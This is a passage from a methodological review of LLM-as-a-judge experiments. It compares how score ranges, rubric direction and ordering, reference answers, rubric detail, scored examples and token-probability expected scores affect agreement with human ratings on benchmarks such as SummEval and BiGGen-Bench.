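4. Output the token with the highest result.

The constant λ sets the assistant's weight in the subtraction. A temperature setting flattens or sharpens the assistant's probabilities beforehand. Subtracting the logarithms ranks the tokens in the same order as dividing p_main by p_assistant^λ, so the example below uses division, which is easier to follow. Its probabilities are invented, and λ is 0.1.

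| Score | Main model | Assistant | Main ÷ assistant^0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

The main model alone would answer 2. The assistant favours 2 much more strongly, so the division penalises 2 and the answer becomes 3.

On SummEval coherence, contrastive decoding gave these Spearman correlations:

| Main model and assistant | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 | Average |
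|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B with 3B | 0.458 | 0.470 | 0.426 | 0.398 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with 1B | 0.363 | 0.390 | 0.337 | 0.408 | 0.375 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with 3B | 0.357 | 0.315 | 0.305 | 0.419 | 0.349 |

Without an assistant, the averages were 0.392 for Qwen and 0.344 for Llama. (In the paper's text, Llama rises from 0.330 to 0.352, which doesn't match the paper's table.) Nearly all of Qwen's gain came on the 2–6 and 3–7 ranges, where it had done badly without an assistant.

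Choosing a good range would have worked just as well as contrastive decoding here. Qwen alone scored 0.468 on 1–5, about the same as its best result with an assistant, and Llama alone on 3–7 scored higher than every Llama combination. Contrastive decoding also needed human ratings, because Fujinuma used those for 10 of the 100 articles to choose λ and the temperature separately for each range and criterion. The same ratings could have been used to pick the range.

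The method can also lower correlation. For relevance on a 2–6 scale, adding the 3B assistant cut Qwen2.5-7B's correlation from 0.398 to 0.134. For coherence on a 1–5 scale, using the 7B model as the assistant cut Qwen2.5-14B's correlation to 0.282. Fujinuma suggests that a larger assistant is more often right, so subtracting its output penalises correct scores. The method needs token probabilities from both models, which providers of commercial models often withhold.

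### Stretching the range for people and models

Li and colleagues varied the range for both human raters and LLM judges. Twelve graduate students each scored the same 150 items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales, with about a week or more between sessions. The items included 25 from each of six benchmarks: STS-B, SummEval, MT-Bench, ToxiGen (statements about social groups), MoralChoice (decisions in moral dilemmas) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Six models scored the same items: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-7B.

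Raters could give fractional scores on every range, so the experiment was meant to change the width of the range but not the number of levels. The number of levels may have changed too, because judges often answer in whole numbers even when a prompt allows decimals.

The table shows absolute-agreement ICC and MAE for all 150 items. The human-model figures compare the average rating from the twelve people with that from the six models.

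| Measure | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC among people | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| ICC among models | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.947 |
| ICC between people and models | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| MAE between people and models, divided by range | 0.111 | 0.122 | 0.115 |

Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 gives the best agreement between people and models, and 0–10 the worst. But on 0–10 the models agreed with one another most, and the people agreed with one another least. The change among people came mostly from the men, whose ICC with one another was 0.904 on 0–5 and 0.836 on 0–10, while the women's barely changed, from 0.933 to 0.932. The men's agreement with the models also fell further, from 0.839 to 0.751, compared with 0.831 to 0.805 for the women. The poor result for 0–10 may therefore be due more to how a few students used that range than to the judges.

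The design also changed the range of the human ratings along with the judge's. Researchers usually have human ratings on a fixed scale and can change only the judge's range, so the experiment doesn't test the choice most of them face.

### Can 25 items rank three ranges?

The overall ranking doesn't hold on every benchmark. These are the ICCs between people and models for each set of 25 items:

| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
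|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The best range was 0–10 on MT-Bench and 0–100 on STS-B. The prompt may have affected the MT-Bench result, because its printed version assigns descriptions to parts of the 0–5 range, such as "Good" for 3.1 to 4.0. A version for another range has to change those descriptions too.

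The best range also varied by model. GPT-4o, Qwen3 and DeepSeek agreed most closely with people on the 0–5 scale, Mistral did best on 0–100, and Gemini and Llama did about equally well on both.

How closely a judge appears to match human ratings also depends on the measure. On 0–5, SummEval and STS-B had nearly the same MAE, about 10% of the range, despite their very different ICCs. The best range for SummEval also depends on the measure. ICC was highest on 0–5, but MAE was slightly lower on 0–100 (9.7% of the range, compared with 10.0% on 0–5).

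Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but a standard approximation can estimate them. With 25 items, an ICC of 0.517 has a 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.75, which covers all three MT-Bench results. With all 150 items, the interval around 0.853 is about 0.80 to 0.89. The differences between numeric ranges are more certain than these intervals suggest, because each range was tested on the same items. Calculating how much more certain requires the individual scores.

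Counting how often each range came first or last gives another rough check. The 0–5 range came first on four of the six benchmarks. If all three ranges were equally good and the benchmarks were independent, one of the ranges would come first on at least four about 30% of the time. The 0–10 range came last on five of the six. Under the same assumptions, one of the ranges would come last on at least five only about 5% of the time. The evidence against 0–10 is therefore stronger than the evidence for 0–5. But the same twelve people scored every benchmark, so the way they used the 0–10 range could have lowered its results on all of them.

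Li and colleagues also checked whether random variation in the judges' replies explained the ranking. They reran Llama and Gemini at four temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.0. Agreement was highest on 0–5 in five of the eight comparisons and on 0–100 in two, and the two scales tied in the other. Li and colleagues call agreement largely insensitive to temperature, but Gemini's ICC on 0–100 was 0.704 at temperature 0.7 and 0.784 at 1.0. That 0.08 difference is larger than the overall gap between 0–5 and 0–10.

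### Changing the range or just asking again

A judge can give the same answer a different score when asked twice. Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024) measured this in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* by having judges score each answer five times on the same scale. The judges also scored the same answers on 1–5, on 1–10, on five verbal levels from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and with yes or no. The study used no human ratings, so it measures the judges' consistency but not their accuracy.

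The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for ratings of harmlessness.

| Judge | 1–5 repeated | 1–10 repeated | 1–5 and 1–10 | 1–5 and verbal levels | Yes/no and 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, temperature 1.0 | 0.954 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.908 | 0.788 |
| Llama-2-7B, temperature 1.0 | 0.683 | 0.801 | 0.678 | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Llama-2-7B, temperature 0.1 | 0.951 | 0.997 | 0.688 | 0.254 | 0.213 |

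For GPT-4 Turbo, switching from a 1–5 scale to 1–10 caused hardly more disagreement than asking again on 1–5. Llama-2-7B looks similar at a temperature of 1.0, because its repeated scores were already unstable. At 0.1, its repeated scores on each range were nearly identical, but its scores still differed between the two ranges. Changing the range therefore did affect the weaker model, though replacing numbers with words affected it far more.

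Li and colleagues also compared each judge's scores across ranges. Mistral's ICC between its 0–5 and 0–10 scores was 0.938 on STS-B but only 0.593 on SummEval. The judges ran at a temperature of 1.0, so some of the disagreement on SummEval is probably the ordinary variation that Lee and colleagues measured.

### Adding levels

The best-known result in favour of a 1–10 scale comes from Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*. They had a 2023 version of GPT-4 score the SummEval summaries on scales with different numbers of levels and compared its scores with the expert ratings. For each scale, they used either one reply at temperature 0 or the average of ten replies at temperature 1. The table shows Kendall's correlation, averaged over the four SummEval criteria.

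| Scale | Levels in one reply | One reply | Average of ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5, whole numbers | 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1–5, in thirds | 13 | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1–10, whole numbers | 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1–100, whole numbers | 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

With single replies, the 1–10 scale did best and 1–5 did worst. Allowing thirds on the 1–5 scale closed most of the gap without changing the ends of the range, so the advantage of 1–10 seems to come mainly from having more levels. Averaging ten replies also creates more levels, and it nearly removed the differences between the scales, with 1–5 slightly ahead. Part of the gain from extra levels may come from fewer ties, which can affect Kendall's correlation even if the judge assesses quality no better.

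The averages don't show how results differed by criterion. For coherence, 1–100 did best with single replies, at 0.463, compared with 0.450 for 1–10. For relevance, 1–100 scored 0.339 and 1–10 scored 0.462.

More levels also help a judge match human averages. In the ten-model comparison in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, judges came closer to people's average 1–7 ratings when they used 0–100 or a 0–1 scale with two decimals:

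| Judge's range | Error for sentiment | Error for toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7, whole numbers | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0–1, decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0–100, whole numbers | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The errors are in points on the 1–7 range. Rounding explains most of the difference. If a judge's errors on 0–100 are normally distributed and average 0.33 points after conversion, rounding its scores to whole numbers on 1–7 would raise the average error to about 0.40, close to the 0.41 observed. For toxicity, the same calculation raises the average error from 0.54 to 0.59, compared with 0.61 observed. The judges probably assessed the sentences about as well on 1–7 as on the finer scales, where rounding added less error.

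### Round numbers and awkward limits

LLM judges don't use all the levels of a 100-point scale. Stureborg and colleagues plotted 64,000 scores that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gave on a 1–100 scale. Most fell between 70 and 100, and almost none were below 60. Scores clustered at round numbers such as 70, 80 and 90, with smaller clusters at 75 and 85. The models gave 90 and 95 far more often than 92. GPT-4 showed the same pattern with GEMBA's translation prompt. Stureborg and colleagues note that people also favour round numbers, and that school grades rarely use the bottom of a 100-point scale.

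The habit persists in newer models. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score its own answers to benchmark questions on many ranges, some of them deliberately awkward. On 6.2–7.2, it gave 58.5% of answers a 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100, although the top score was 7.2. On 0–5, it gave 78.9% of answers the full 5, which converts to 100. The underlying judgements were probably the same, but the converted scores were very different.

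The researchers counted how many scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100 compared with the judge's own scores on 0–100:

| Range | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|
| 6–7 | 16.0% |
| 6.2–7.2 | 81.5% |
| 3–4 | 15.9% |
| 3.7–4.7 | 59.2% |
| 1.3–2.04 | 12.1% |

Decimal limits alone didn't cause trouble. On the 1.3–2.04 range, the judge often gave 2.0, which converts to 95 out of 100. The figure for 3.7–4.7 is less reliable than it looks because the most common score, 4.6, converts to exactly 90. A tiny rounding error in the software could therefore decide whether that score counts as more than 10 points below a perfect score.

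Instructing GPT-5-mini to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer made its scores more consistent across the two ranges. For mathematics problems, the share of scores on 6.2–7.2 that differed by more than 10 points from those on 0–5 fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For open-ended requests, where it's harder to say when an answer deserves full marks, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

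Common ranges also gave different results, not just unusual ones like 6.2–7.2. For the same open-ended answers, GPT-5-mini's average score, converted to a 100-point scale, was 97.4 with the 0–5 range and 93.3 with both 0–10 and 0–100. A company that switched its judge from 0–5 to 0–10 could mistake this difference for a drop in quality. The same change moved scores by more than 10 points for 4.8% of the mathematics answers and 20.0% of answers to requests with detailed instructions.

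Stronger judges' scores usually changed less with the range. Scores on the 0–5 range and the awkward 0.74–1.48 range differed by more than 10 points in 5.3% of cases for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 94.0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Kim and colleagues had no human ratings, so their results don't show which range brings judge scores closest to human ratings.

### Why the studies name different best ranges

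| Study | What changed | Judge | Measure | Best range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujinuma | shift | Qwen2.5-14B | Spearman | 1–5 |
| Fujinuma | shift | Llama-3.1-8B | Spearman | 3–7 |
| Li and colleagues | stretch, with fractions allowed | average of six models | ICC | 0–5 |
| Stureborg and colleagues | stretch and more levels | GPT-4 | Kendall | 1–10 |
| *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* | shift, stretch and more levels | ten reasoning models | MAE | 0–1 or 0–100 |

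The table shows Fujinuma's results for coherence. The results conflict most sharply on SummEval, where a ten-point scale did best for Stureborg and colleagues and worst for Li and colleagues. One scale started at 1 and the other at 0, but other differences probably matter more.

A judge limited to whole numbers has twice as many levels on a 1–10 scale as on a 1–5 scale, but a judge that can give fractional scores gains no such advantage from the wider range. Results also depend on the measure, because differences in strictness and spread between the judge and human raters affect ICC but not Kendall's correlation. A ten-point scale could therefore improve a judge's ranking of summaries while making its scores less like people's.

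The two studies also used different human ratings. Stureborg and colleagues compared every scale with the same expert ratings from 1 to 5, whereas Li and colleagues collected new ratings from students on each range. Stureborg and colleagues' result comes from one model on all 1,600 summaries, and Li and colleagues' result is the average of six models on 25 items.

The ten-model comparison is the most relevant for someone with a fixed set of human ratings, because it kept the human ratings the same and tested recent models. It suggests that a judge needn't use the same range as the human raters. A finer scale can bring the judge's scores closer to human labels that are averages. If each label is a single whole number and the goal is an exact match, the finer scores have to be rounded back to the human scale, which removes much of that benefit.

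The choice of model can matter more than the choice among ordinary ranges. In the ten-model comparison, changing the model shifted toxicity bias by 0.15 points, while changing the range shifted it by an average of 0.19 points, or 0.07 with −3 to 3 left out. On 0–5, Li and colleagues found an ICC with human ratings of 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral, a gap more than four times as large as the one between their best and worst ranges. A model's ranking can also depend on the range. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three of the ten models on the seven-point ranges but between eighth and tenth on 0–100. A team that picks a model on one range should therefore retest it before switching to another.

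## Experiments that change score descriptions and direction on a fixed range

Researchers have tested whether LLM judges follow a rubric's words or the numbers beside them by changing one or the other while keeping the score range the same.

Some changes keep the rubric's meaning and test whether the judge is consistent. If 1 means excellent instead of 5, or the descriptions appear in a different order, a judge that follows the words should reach the same verdicts as before. Other changes, such as fuller descriptions or examples with their human scores, tell the judge more about how people rated. These could teach it the raters' convention, which a bare "1 to 5" can't do. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) treats inconsistent reading of a rubric and mismatch with the human scale as separate failures. The experiments below show why, since a judge can improve on either one without improving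 on the other.

### Reversing the scale

Chanwoo Kim, Doyun Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, had seven judges score texts from five benchmarks with a normal rubric and a reversed one, in which 1 meant excellent. They then converted the reversed scores back:

converted score = minimum + maximum − score

On a 1–5 scale this is 6 − score, so a reversed 1 becomes a 5 and a reversed 4 becomes a 2.

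Some disagreement between directions is ordinary variation between runs. To allow for it, the researchers ran the normal prompt a second time and computed a deficit:

deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a converted reversed run

Both terms are exact-match rates. The table shows the results for five of the judges on SummEval, with deficits calculated before rounding.

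| Judge | Two normal runs | Normal and reversed | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |

Reversing the scale affected Gemma more than gpt-5.4, although their agreement between the two directions was similar, at 0.808 and 0.819. Gemma repeated its own scores almost perfectly, so nearly all of its disagreement came from the reversal. Most of gpt-5.4's disagreement would have appeared without the reversal. This matters because averaging repeated runs wouldn't remove an error caused by the scale's direction.

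The deficit exceeded 0.02 in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. The researchers chose 0.02 as a rough allowance for the noise between identical runs. The largest deficit was Gemma's 0.333 on MT-Bench, but that benchmark used a 1–10 scale, so the figure isn't comparable with the others.

The judges still mostly followed the score descriptions. A judge that ignored them and gave the same numbers in both directions would match itself only on items it scored 3, because 3 is the only score that stays the same when converted with 6 − score. Even gpt-4o-mini matched on 65% of items. These results would fit judges that mostly read the descriptions correctly but also prefer certain numbers, since a judge that leans towards 4 leans towards "good" in one direction and "poor" in the other.

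A reversed rubric may also be harder to apply. Chanwoo Kim and colleagues checked this by running gpt-4o-mini twice in each direction on part of SummEval. Two normal runs agreed on 90.2% of scores and two reversed runs on 86.6%, but a normal and a reversed run agreed on only 65.0%. The reversed prompt made the judge slightly less consistent, but not nearly enough to explain the much lower agreement between directions.

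For six of the seven judges, the SummEval deficit was smallest for consistency with the article and largest for coherence or relevance. The researchers hypothesize that the numbers may have more influence on coherence because it requires a general impression, while a judge can check consistency against the source text. On BiGGen-Bench, safety had the second-largest average deficit even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

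### Averaging the two directions

The proposed remedy is to score each text in both directions and average the results. If a judge gives a 4 on the normal scale and a 1 on the reversed scale, the 1 converts to a 5, and the average is 4.5.

This raised Kendall's correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations on SummEval and BiGGen-Bench, compared with a single normal run. The 95% interval excluded zero in nine of them. Most gains were between 0.01 and 0.02. On SummEval, the correlation rose from 0.394 to 0.408 for Gemma but fell from 0.331 to 0.330 for gpt-5.4.

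Averaging any two runs can help, however, so a fair test compares a mixed pair (one normal run and one reversed) with two runs in the same direction. The researchers did this for four open models on all five benchmarks. The mixed pair never clearly beat both the normal pair and the reversed pair in any of the 20 cases.

On SummEval, Gemma's mixed pair did slightly worse than the average of its two normal runs, by 0.0065, although it had earlier beaten a single normal run by 0.015. The two normal runs were almost identical, so averaging them should be little better than using one. However, the two comparisons used different samples and handled ties differently, so the earlier gain may come from half points breaking ties, with no improvement in judgement.

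None of these tests measured error in points. If a judge tends to give high numbers, its scores on the normal scale will be too high, and its scores on the reversed scale will be too low once converted back. Averaging the two could bring the result closer to the human scale, but the errors would cancel completely only if they were the same size, which reversing the scale doesn't guarantee.

### Reordering and relabelling the scores

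In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Qingquan Li, Shaoyu Dou and colleagues kept 5 as the best score but changed how the rubric presented the scale. Their basic prompt listed the score descriptions from 1 to 5. One variant listed them from 5 to 1 and another in random order, with each number keeping its description. Two other variants replaced the digits 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v. Five judges scored at temperature 0.

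The table shows results for two of the judges on the 2,780 human-rated responses in BiGGen-Bench. "Changed" is the share of scores that differed from those given with the basic prompt, and the correlations are Spearman correlations with human ratings.

| Rubric | GPT-4o: changed | GPT-4o: correlation | Qwen3-8B: changed | Qwen3-8B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | – | 0.567 | – | 0.509 |
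| 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
| Random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letters | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

Listing the top score first changed almost half of Qwen3-8B's scores, mostly by one point, yet their correlation with human ratings rose slightly. A large shift in scores is therefore weak evidence of whether they got better or worse.

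The study did not rerun the basic prompt, so an unknown share of these changes comes from ordinary variation between runs. That share is probably small for GPT-4o, because in the reversal study the smaller gpt-4o-mini changed only about 6% of its BiGGen-Bench scores between identical runs.

Qingquan Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional rubrics, such as a descending list or letter grades. The evidence for any particular format is weak, because a correlation of 0.57 across 2,780 responses has a standard error of about 0.013 and the best format differed between judges. On BiGGen-Bench, a randomly ordered rubric gave GPT-4o its highest correlation and DeepSeek-V3 its lowest.

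Order may matter because choosing a score from a list of descriptions resembles answering a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten orderings of a five-point rubric, in which every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last description 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite pattern, with 16.8% for the last and 27.8% for the first, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

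When scores are listed from 1 to 5, a bias toward the last position favors a score of 5. Gemma-3-27B would therefore tend to score too high and GPT-OSS-20B too low. This could look like a difference in rating convention, although it comes from the layout.

Compared with ten runs in the usual order, averaging over the ten orderings raised the Pearson correlation with SummEval's expert ratings by 0.083 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.018 for GPT-OSS-120B. Across six judges and two human-rated datasets, correlation clearly improved in 8 of 12 cases and clearly fell in none. Random orderings worked about as well as the balanced set, and for the judges that benefited, three orderings gave roughly two-thirds of the gain. The judges ran at temperature 0, where repeating one prompt produces little variety, so some of the gain probably comes from averaging varied scores rather than from removing the position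 preference.

Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that when one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, changing the order of the criteria shifted the scores.

### A reference answer with a score attached

Many judge prompts include a reference answer, and Qingquan Li and colleagues tested the effect of attaching a score to it. BiGGen-Bench and FLASK, a benchmark of knowledge and problem-solving tasks, include reference answers for a score of 5. For scores 1 to 4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 took turns writing answers to match each score's description and checking the result.

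Adding the 5-point reference answer changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen-Bench, about twice as many as reordering the rubric did. It also consistently gave judges some of their highest correlations with human ratings. In a separate check that took the majority of three replies, GPT-4o with the reference answer reached a Spearman correlation of 0.605 on BiGGen-Bench and 0.634 on FLASK, compared with 0.567 and 0.553 for the basic prompt with one reply. Voting may explain some of that gain, but the reference answer also added information about the task, which is a good reason for scores to change.

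When the reference was worth 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give other answers a score close to the reference's. The researchers had started the project after seeing a similar problem in a judge for a financial assistant, where adding a single 4-point example shifted the scores of unrelated answers.

A reference answer with full marks can convey part of a rating convention because it shows what raters expect of a 5, but it doesn't show how many points they would take off for a given flaw.

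### How much detail a rubric needs

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) measured both consistency and human agreement. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored BiGGen-Bench responses five times each, with and without the evaluation criteria and the reference answer. In the table, consistency is Krippendorff's alpha among a judge's five scores, and the correlation is between the average of those scores and the human rating.

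| Prompt | GPT-4o: consistency | GPT-4o: correlation | Llama: consistency | Llama: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.908 | 0.666 | 0.806 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.921 | 0.638 | 0.824 | 0.581 |
| Reference only | 0.909 | 0.591 | 0.807 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.896 | 0.487 | 0.758 | 0.346 |

Removing the criteria left both judges as consistent as before but lowered each one's correlation with human scores by at least 0.075. Removing the reference made both judges slightly more consistent but reduced their agreement with people. Testing only whether the judges gave stable scores would have missed both declines.

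Yamauchi and colleagues also removed some of the five score descriptions. Describing only scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with human ratings, although the difference from describing all five was small. They suggest reconsidering whether the middle descriptions are needed.

That may be sound advice for ranking, but a correlation can't show whether a judge's 3 means the same as a person's 3. Descriptions of the middle scores can specify how much a flaw should lower the score, as STS-B's do. A judge given descriptions of only the lowest and highest scores has to set the boundary between a 3 and a 4 itself, and it could rank the texts well while setting that boundary in a different place than human raters do.

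The developers of Salamandra, a family of language models, described every score so that they would know what each one meant, even though earlier work suggested that less detailed rubrics might correlate better with human ratings (*Salamandra Technical Report*, 2025). For some criteria, they couldn't write five descriptions that even human experts could tell apart, so they used a two-level scale instead.

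Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, compared three levels of instruction on eight human-rated datasets. The generic prompt asked for a quality score from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The second prompt also named the criterion, such as coherence, and the third defined it and described every score. These are the average Pearson correlations with human ratings for four of the judges:

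| Judge | Generic | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

GPT-4 Turbo improved when the prompt named the criterion, but adding the rest of the rubric made almost no further difference. The paper reports that detailed instructions helped by no more than 4%, but Llama 3 8B's correlation rose by 0.096 from the generic prompt to the full rubric, so the 4% figure understates the benefit for some models. Phi-3 did worse with the full rubric than with the criterion's name alone.

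A more detailed prompt helped most where a model's default standard for good writing suited the task poorly. On a dataset of creative stories, the average correlation rose from 0.193 with the generic prompt to 0.340 with the full rubric. For harmlessness, it rose from 0.486 to 0.928. On a dialogue dataset, it barely changed, from 0.421 to 0.426, and for one criterion, metacognition, it fell from 0.454 to 0.330.

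Score descriptions also help only if the judge can tell which one applies. When Murugadoss and colleagues looked at scores for logical correctness, only GPT-4 gave low scores to faulty solutions. The other models mostly rated them highly.

This experiment measured only correlation, so it could have missed an effect of detailed rubrics on strictness. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* measured its ten reasoning models' errors in points against human ratings from 1 to 7. The short prompt described the ends of the scale and gave three scored examples. The long prompt described every score and added more examples, scoring principles and a step-by-step procedure.

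| Prompt | Error for sentiment | Error for toxicity | Size of bias for toxicity | Same, without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Short | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Long | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The long prompt clearly reduced the error for toxicity but made little difference for sentiment, where the minimal prompt already worked well. The people rating toxicity had seen a description of all seven scores, so the long prompt brought the judges' instructions closer to the raters' instructions. The long prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much the descriptions contributed. Part of the improvement in bias came from clearing up the confusing −3 to 3 scale, and on the other scales the short prompt did as well as the long one.

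A more detailed prompt can also change how strict a judge is. In another task from the same study, the models marked answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 81% of their mistakes with the minimal prompt and 52% with the long prompt, while overall accuracy hardly changed. On a rating scale, becoming stricter in this way would help only if the judge had been more lenient than the human raters.

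### Scored examples from the human dataset

A scored example shows the judge a text together with the rating people gave it. It can convey rating habits missing from the rubric, such as giving a 5 to a summary with a clumsy sentence as long as the facts are right.

The clock-drawing study described earlier gives the most direct evidence that scored examples can help a judge match human scores. GPT-5 gave a 5 to far more of the drawings that people had scored 5 when its prompt included scored drawings. The rubric and range stayed the same, so the examples must have changed how the model used the top of the scale.

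Researchers disagree about whether it is better to put rated examples in the prompt or to correct the scores afterwards. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used the same human-rated items either as examples in the prompt or to fit an affine map for each rubric. With fewer than about 40 items, the effect of the fitted map was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, while the examples improved the judge. But in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), examples did worse than fitted corrections. The number of rated items may explain the difference, because a fitted correction becomes more reliable as items are added, while a prompt can hold only a limited number of examples.

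The choice of examples also matters. The ten-model comparison used sentences that raters largely agreed on and whose average rating was close to the score they illustrated. These examples are clear, but they leave out borderline texts, on which strict and lenient groups of raters would differ most.

*A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) instead drew its new rubric examples from the judge's mistakes. Two people with surgical knowledge rated 30 comments that the model had already scored from 1 to 5. When both gave a comment the same score and the model had given a different one, the comment went into the rubric as an example, with at most two new examples per score. The examples therefore show the judge where it disagreed with the raters, although two people are a small sample of how any group uses the scale.

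Another approach is to choose examples separately for each text. The judge in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) received relevant examples from a set of 36 rated items, each with all five human ratings and the raters' reasons. Unlike an average, the separate ratings show the judge where people disagreed.

Whatever the method, the examples can't also serve as test items, because the judge has seen their scores. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) drew its examples from 20% of 97 human-rated stories, grouping stories with similar scores and picking representative ones. It used the other 80% to check the judge against human ratings.

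## Experiments on the probabilities behind a score

When a judge replies "3", it may have given that token a probability of 95% or only 40%, and the reply is the same in both cases. Researchers use the token probabilities to compute fractional scores and to correct for the judge's preference for certain numbers, without retraining the judge.

### Computing an expected score

Take a prompt that asks for a helpfulness rating from 0 to 4 and ends with "Helpfulness (0-4):". Suppose the model gives these invented probabilities for the next token:

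| Next token | Probability | Renormalised | Score × renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.022 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.133 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.578 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.267 | 1.07 |
| anything else | 0.10 | – | – |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Keep only the tokens that are valid scores. Here they hold 0.90 of the probability.
2. Divide each of their probabilities by that total, so that they add up to 1.
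3. Multiply each score by its new probability and add the results.

expected score = Σ (s × p(s)) / Σ p(s)

The expected score is 3.09, while the usual reply would be 3. If you skip the second step, you get 2.78, because the missing 10% then counts as a score of 0. Many interfaces return the logarithms of the probabilities, so you have to exponentiate them first.

One score can also correspond to more than one token. Many models have separate tokens for "3" and for "3" with a leading space, and their probabilities need to be added together. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no". *ReGround* (2026), which has a model choose between A and B, strips the spaces before matching tokens.

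### Long numbers, short lists and reasoning

A score of 10 or 85 may take more than one token. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a check on a Qwen2.5-72B judge that scored text from 0 to 100. The judge's first token was almost always a single digit, so a program that read only that token would have recorded an 85 as an 8. It would also have rejected every response as below the minimum coherence score, without reporting an error. The researchers instead had the judge write out the full number in a fixed format, which solved the problem but produced mostly round numbers.

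Reading only the first token of a score can be just as bad a mistake on a 1–10 scale. Suppose a judge gives a 60% chance to 10 and a 40% chance to 9, and its model writes 10 as two tokens, "1" and "0". The correct expected score is 9.6, but reading only the first token gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9, or 4.2.

To find the correct probability of a score with more than one digit, such as 85, you multiply the probability of "8" by the probability of "5" after "8", and then by the probability that the number ends there. Doing this for every score requires a separate query for each possible first digit, which is easy with a model on your own computer but expensive through a commercial interface. Ranges such as 0–9 and 1–9 avoid the problem because every score is one digit.

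Some interfaces return only the most probable tokens. OpenAI's returns 20, which is enough for a nine-point scale but not always for a hundred-point one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that when GPT-4o scored from 1 to 99 without reasoning first, the score tokens on that list accounted for only 88% to 90% of the probability. If the visible 88% averaged 80 and the missing 12% averaged 60, the true expected score would be 77.6, but the score calculated from the list would be 80.

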